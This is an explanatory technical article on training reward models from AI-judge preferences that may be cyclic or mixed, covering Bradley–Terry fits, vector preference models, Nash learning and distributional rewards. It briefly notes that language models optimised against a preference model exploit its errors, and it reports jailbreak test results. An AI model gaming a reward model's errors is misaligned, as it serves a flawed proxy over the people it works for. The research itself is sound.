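If a judge's preferences are cyclic, or if it switches between rankings, no set of scores can reproduce its verdicts, however many verdicts the developer collects. Training still produces a score for every answer, and the developer can't detect the problem from the scores alone.

### Equal scores from a cycle

Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, and the dataset has equally many verdicts on each pair. The reward-model loss is smallest when the scores correctly predict each answer's total number of wins. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and one third of those with C, which adds up to 1, and the same holds for B and C. Equal scores predict that each answer wins half its comparisons with each rival, which also adds up to 1. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same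 score, as it would for an indifferent judge.

Equal scores also give an average loss of log 2, or 0.693 per verdict, with either judge. The judges differ only in how far a more flexible model could lower that loss. No model can do better for the indifferent judge, but for the judge with cyclic preferences, a model that gave the usual winner of each pair in the cycle a probability of two thirds would reach 0.637.

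The scores are equal only because the data are balanced. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to the judge's choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the developer never compares A with C, the best fit scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. The reward model then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although the judge would pick C two thirds of the time.

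Paraphrases can also unbalance the scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and that adding near-copies can change the scores of other answers. If a reworded copy of C joins the cycle and every pair is compared equally often, B has two rivals that it usually beats and A has two that it usually loses to. B then gets the highest score and A the lowest, even though the judge's preferences haven't changed.

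### Average win rates and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting one score per answer to mixed preferences ranks the answers by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.

The proof is short. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

average over z of logistic( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y beats z),

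where z runs over the pool of answers and a comparison of y with itself counts as one half. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises with r(y) and is the same function for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the result holds for an idealised case with unlimited verdicts, in which each answer can take any score. It also requires the developer to draw both answers in each pair from the same pool. A real reward model is trained on a few comparisons per prompt and has to generalise, so it follows the rule only approximately.

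Under this rule, a criterion that the judge uses in a minority of calls can have no effect on the final order. Suppose a judge uses accuracy in 70% of its calls and ranks the answers A, B, C, but uses brevity in the other 30% and ranks them C, B, A. The average win rates are 70% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C, and the fitted scores are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58. Any share for accuracy above one half gives the same order, so a language model that only maximises this score will always produce A, even if brevity decided 49% of the calls.

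In practice, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result is then

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(β r(y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The size of the gaps now matters, so a large minority slows the shift towards A. It still doesn't make the trained model favour the short answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, but a minority needs the information badly. Suppose reading about the grants leaves each student in the well-off 80% one unit worse off and each student in the other 20% twenty units better off. Including the information then has an average benefit of 3.2 units, but answers that include it lose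 80% of the comparisons. The comparisons show which answer each student prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data, even with an unlimited amount of it. A judge that checks for dangerous advice in only one call out of five could create the same problem.

Ranking answers by average win rate can also contradict the majority. Suppose a judge ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst in 51% of its calls and B, C, A in the other 49%. A beats each rival 51% of the time, but B always beats C, so B's average win rate is 74.5% and the reward model puts B first. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developer reduces each pair to its majority verdict before training, the ranking follows the number of rivals each answer beats. In this example, that puts A first. Majority voting is a sensible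 way to remove random errors, but it can change which answer wins when criteria conflict.

### Vectors in place of scores

A model that reads two answers together, as a prompted judge does, can represent a cycle. But comparing 20 answers this way takes 190 readings, and the result may depend on their order. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It reads each answer once and gives it a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that A beats B are

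s(A, B) = λ (x_A y_B − y_A x_B),

where (x_A, y_A) is A's vector and λ is a scale that the model sets for each prompt. Exchanging A and B reverses the sign and changes nothing else. This property, antisymmetry, guarantees that the two predicted win rates add up to 100%. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which λ and every y are 1, because s(A, B) is then x_A − x_B.

To represent the cycle, place the three answers a third of a turn apart on a circle:

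A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866).

Then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal 0.866λ. With λ = 0.8, the log-odds are 0.693, so each answer beats the next two thirds of the time. Larger versions of the model add up the results from several such planes. With enough planes, they can represent any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cycles they built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the preferences, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. No ranking can get more than two of the three verdicts in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry could not have exceeded 67%. The test confirms that the model can learn cycles, but because the researchers constructed them, it doesn't show that cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

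On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled answer pairs, the best version of the vector model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with the small Gemma-2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures don't show whether modelling cycles contributed to the improvement, since a vector can also help a model fit an ordinary ranking.

Language models trained with the vector model also wrote longer answers. In one comparison with 8B reward models, replacing Bradley–Terry with the vector model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.6% to 41.5%. But average length grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens, and the length-adjusted win rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0%.

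### Answers that no rival beats on average

A vector model predicts which of two answers wins, but in a cycle every answer loses to another, so a developer still has to decide what the language model should produce. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training it to produce a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. They treat training as a game between two language models, where each model's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can gain by changing only its own mix.

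For the two-thirds cycle, let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in the mix. Its win rates are

- a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3 against a rival that always answers A,
- 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3 against one that always answers B, and
- a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2 against one that always answers C.

These always add up to 150%, so the lowest can reach 50% only if all three do. That happens only when a, b and c are all one third.

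A reward model gives the three answers equal scores, so penalised training leaves the starting mix unchanged. If the language model began by answering A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, it would continue to do so, and a rival that always answered C would beat it 62% of the time.

Tiny differences in win rates can change which response a reward model scores highest. Suppose A beats B 68% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 66% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, so training without a regularisation penalty produces only A, although the judge usually prefers C to A. The Nash equilibrium is a mix of 32% A, 32% B and 36% C. If A's win rate over B falls to 64%, the reward model scores B highest, but the equilibrium moves only to 35% A, 35% B and 30% C. Munos and colleagues make this argument with three groups of people whose preferences together form a cycle.

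To approach the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues first train a model that predicts the winner of any pair. The language model then writes one answer, and a blend of its current and starting versions writes another. The first answer's reward is its predicted probability of winning. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the equilibrium unique, but the penalty also pulls the equilibrium towards the starting model's mix of answers.

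Nash training handles paraphrases better than a reward model does. If C has a reworded copy, the two versions share C's third of the unpenalised equilibrium, and A and B each keep their own third.

Training toward an equilibrium does nothing for a minority criterion when one answer beats every rival. If a judge uses accuracy in 70% of its calls and A wins only on accuracy, A beats both B and C 70% of the time, so the equilibrium is to answer A every time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that any extra answers are then wasted, because a user who asks for two gets A twice. The paper proposes a game with more players that rewards useful variety. At its equilibrium, a user who picks the best of k answers prefers that choice to any single rival answer at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is two thirds for two answers and three quarters for three.

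An equilibrium guarantees results only as measured by the AI judge's verdicts. If position bias or a crude rule of thumb leads the judge to prefer three answers in a cycle, one of them may be plainly worse than the others, and the trained model would still produce it about a third of the time.

### Several scores for each answer

If the judge switches between consistent rankings, a reward model can score each answer separately under each ranking and give each ranking a weight. Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures of rankings to language models' choices, and Cai and Zheng use them to describe groups of users. As in Condorcet's example, three equally weighted rankings can almost exactly reproduce a cycle in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time, so a good fit to that cycle doesn't show whether the judge mixes rankings or follows a noisy cyclic rule. If each answer beats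 the next 80% of the time, no mixture of rankings fits, but the vector model still does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, a neural network predicts the mean and spread of each answer's score, and Thurstone's 1927 formula gives the probability that one answer beats another. This version can't produce a cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Another version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, can produce one. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, with each answer's three scores equally likely. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Both versions treat the scores of different answers as independent, so they can represent an answer whose score varies, but not a case where one answer scores high exactly when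 another scores low.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried both versions on a dataset in which human raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The training data didn't show which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers then tested the reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious versions rank each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

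| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

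Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model, so the benefit came from applying that rule to the distributions. The rule suits jailbreaks because a harmful answer should lose however helpful it is. It would work less well when accuracy conflicts with brevity, because it would favour mediocre answers that don't score badly on either criterion.

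The distributions may also help a developer detect mixed criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of score variation that comes from differences between the answers' means. In the mean-and-spread version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A judge that guesses would also lower the share, so a low value doesn't show that the judge switches criteria.

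Developers often don't know which criterion a human rater applied. With an AI judge, they can name a criterion in each call, record it and train a separate reward model for each criterion. They can then deliberately choose how much weight each criterion gets. For this to work, they need to know which criteria matter, and the judge has to follow its instructions, which it may not do reliably.

### A ranking plus a cycle

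A plain vector model has trouble representing an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. In two dimensions, an answer beats those that lie less than half a turn ahead of it. The three answers in a cycle surround the centre of the circle, so no half-turn contains them all, and no fourth answer can beat all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this and shows that adding a fixed number of dimensions doesn't solve the problem for every cycle.

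Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + s(A, B).

In the example, s always lies between −0.8 and 0.8. If D scores 2 and the answers in the cycle each score 0, D beats each of them at least 77% of the time, and the cycle among them remains.

Huang and colleagues compared the models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers in most categories.

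| Reward model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vectors, 2 dimensions | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| Vectors, 4 dimensions | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions plus a score | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid, 4 dimensions plus a score | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The vector model's large advantage on the original RewardBench has nearly disappeared here. The hybrid's lead is also small, and Huang and colleagues' own checks give reason for caution about it. When they removed one component of the hybrid at a time, its average changed by anything from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.6. They also highlight the hybrid's score on questions with several equally valid answers, which was 74.5% with Llama, against 73.5% for Bradley–Terry. The percentages in that category are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the lead a single question.

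The gains were larger in language models trained with these preference models. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 40.9% using Bradley–Terry, 42.1% using vectors and 46.8% using the hybrid and a new training schedule. Training the larger Gemma-2-9B raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.4% to 48.8% with Bradley–Terry and to 52.2% with the full hybrid method.

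The training schedule makes it hard to attribute these gains to cycles. In round t, it multiplies the ordinary scores by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. Over three rounds, the cyclic part gets 0%, 29% and 42% of its full weight, while the ordinary scores always get more than their full weight. The whole method worked better than the alternatives Huang and colleagues tried, but training on the scores first may explain much of the improvement.

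### Separate dimensions of quality

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain from the vector model. Their method, GPRL, builds on GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. GPRL uses a vector model with three planes. In each plane, it averages an answer's results against the rest of the group. It rescales these averages so that no plane dominates, then adds the three together. A monitor reduces the weight of any plane that starts to account for too much of the variation between answers.

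The table shows AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward models have 8 billion parameters. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reward model, and SPPO is designed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

| Training method | Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | None | 44.7% | 40.5% | 1,825 |
| SPPO | Bradley–Terry | 42.6% | 40.9% | 1,948 |
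| SPPO | Vectors | 39.5% | 41.6% | 2,385 |
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry | 41.9% | 40.5% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | Vectors | 56.5% | 48.3% | 1,600 |

GPRL also led on three other benchmarks by smaller margins. On MT-Bench, for example, it scored 8.33 out of 10, compared with 7.69 for GRPO and 8.12 for the best SPPO run.

The vector model alone can't explain the improvement, since it lowered SPPO's length-adjusted win rate. The ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain it either. One plane is enough to represent a cycle, but GPRL with one plane reached only 44.2%, about 12 points less than with three. Averaging over the group also cancels a balanced cycle, because A's win over B offsets its loss to C.

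A more plausible explanation is that GPRL keeps several aspects of quality separate and stops the language model from exploiting one of them. Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered performance by about 4 points. Switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.7 points after three passes through the training prompts and by 8.7 after five. Training with several ordinary scores, each rescaled separately, would show whether the antisymmetric form matters, but none of the baselines in the main comparison does this.

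### The cost of flexibility

A model that can represent cycles needs more data to estimate each preference well. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work this out for K answers, with n independent verdicts on every pair. They assume that one set of scores really does lie behind the verdicts, with

P(A beats B) = 1/2 + r(A) − r(B).

An unrestricted model has to estimate each pair from that pair's verdicts alone. A score-based model can also use indirect evidence when it compares A and B, because their results against every other answer help to estimate their scores. Formenti and colleagues derive upper limits on the largest error in any pair. With 20 answers and 50 verdicts per pair, the limits at 95% confidence are 30 percentage points for the unrestricted model and 11 for the score-based one. The ratio of the first limit to the second grows roughly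 with the square root of the number of answers.

A language model trained to produce answers with high predicted win rates will tend to produce ones that the preference model overrates. Larger errors leave more to exploit in training, so even a few can do disproportionate damage.

The calculation gives upper limits on error for two extreme cases, and actual errors may be much smaller. The General Preference Model shares one neural network across all prompts and gives each answer only a few numbers, so its upper limit should lie somewhere between those two.

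More importantly, the calculation assumes that one score per response can fit the judge's preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, which is off by 16.7 percentage points however much data there is. Estimating each pair separately from n verdicts gives a typical error of √(0.222 / n), which is smaller than 16.7 points once n exceeds eight. But most judge pipelines make only one call per pair, and with so little data the scores are usually closer to the truth even when the cycle is real.

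Formenti and colleagues also trained language models to find weaknesses in a group of five vector-type preference models, meaning pairs on which the five disagreed strongly and their average prediction contradicted an AI judge's reference verdict. Such pairs made up 9.6% of those the trained models produced, compared with 4.4% for the untrained ones, so optimisation can find this kind of error. The experiment had no matching group of Bradley–Terry models, so it doesn't test whether vector models have more of these errors.

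If the cycles are noise, a flexible model will fit the noise. When three answers are equally good and the judge compares each pair once, the verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. A two-dimensional vector model can fit all eight possible patterns of verdicts perfectly, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that the judge's preferences are cyclic. Fitting an accidental cycle does little harm when the answers really are equal, since any mix of them is acceptable. It matters when one answer is best but the judge often picks a worse one. An accidental cycle could then lead Nash training to produce the best answer only a third of the time, whereas pooling evidence from many comparisons might have ranked it first.

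Before choosing a flexible model, a developer can fit both kinds of model to part of the data and compare their losses on new verdicts. The new verdicts should cover both orders of each pair, because a cycle caused by position bias would reappear if the order stayed the same. For a judge with the two-thirds cycle on every prompt, the correct flexible model lowers the loss by 0.057 per verdict, and about 130 new verdicts are enough for the difference to exceed twice its standard error. If only a few prompts have cycles, the average difference will be much smaller, and detecting it will take far more verdicts.
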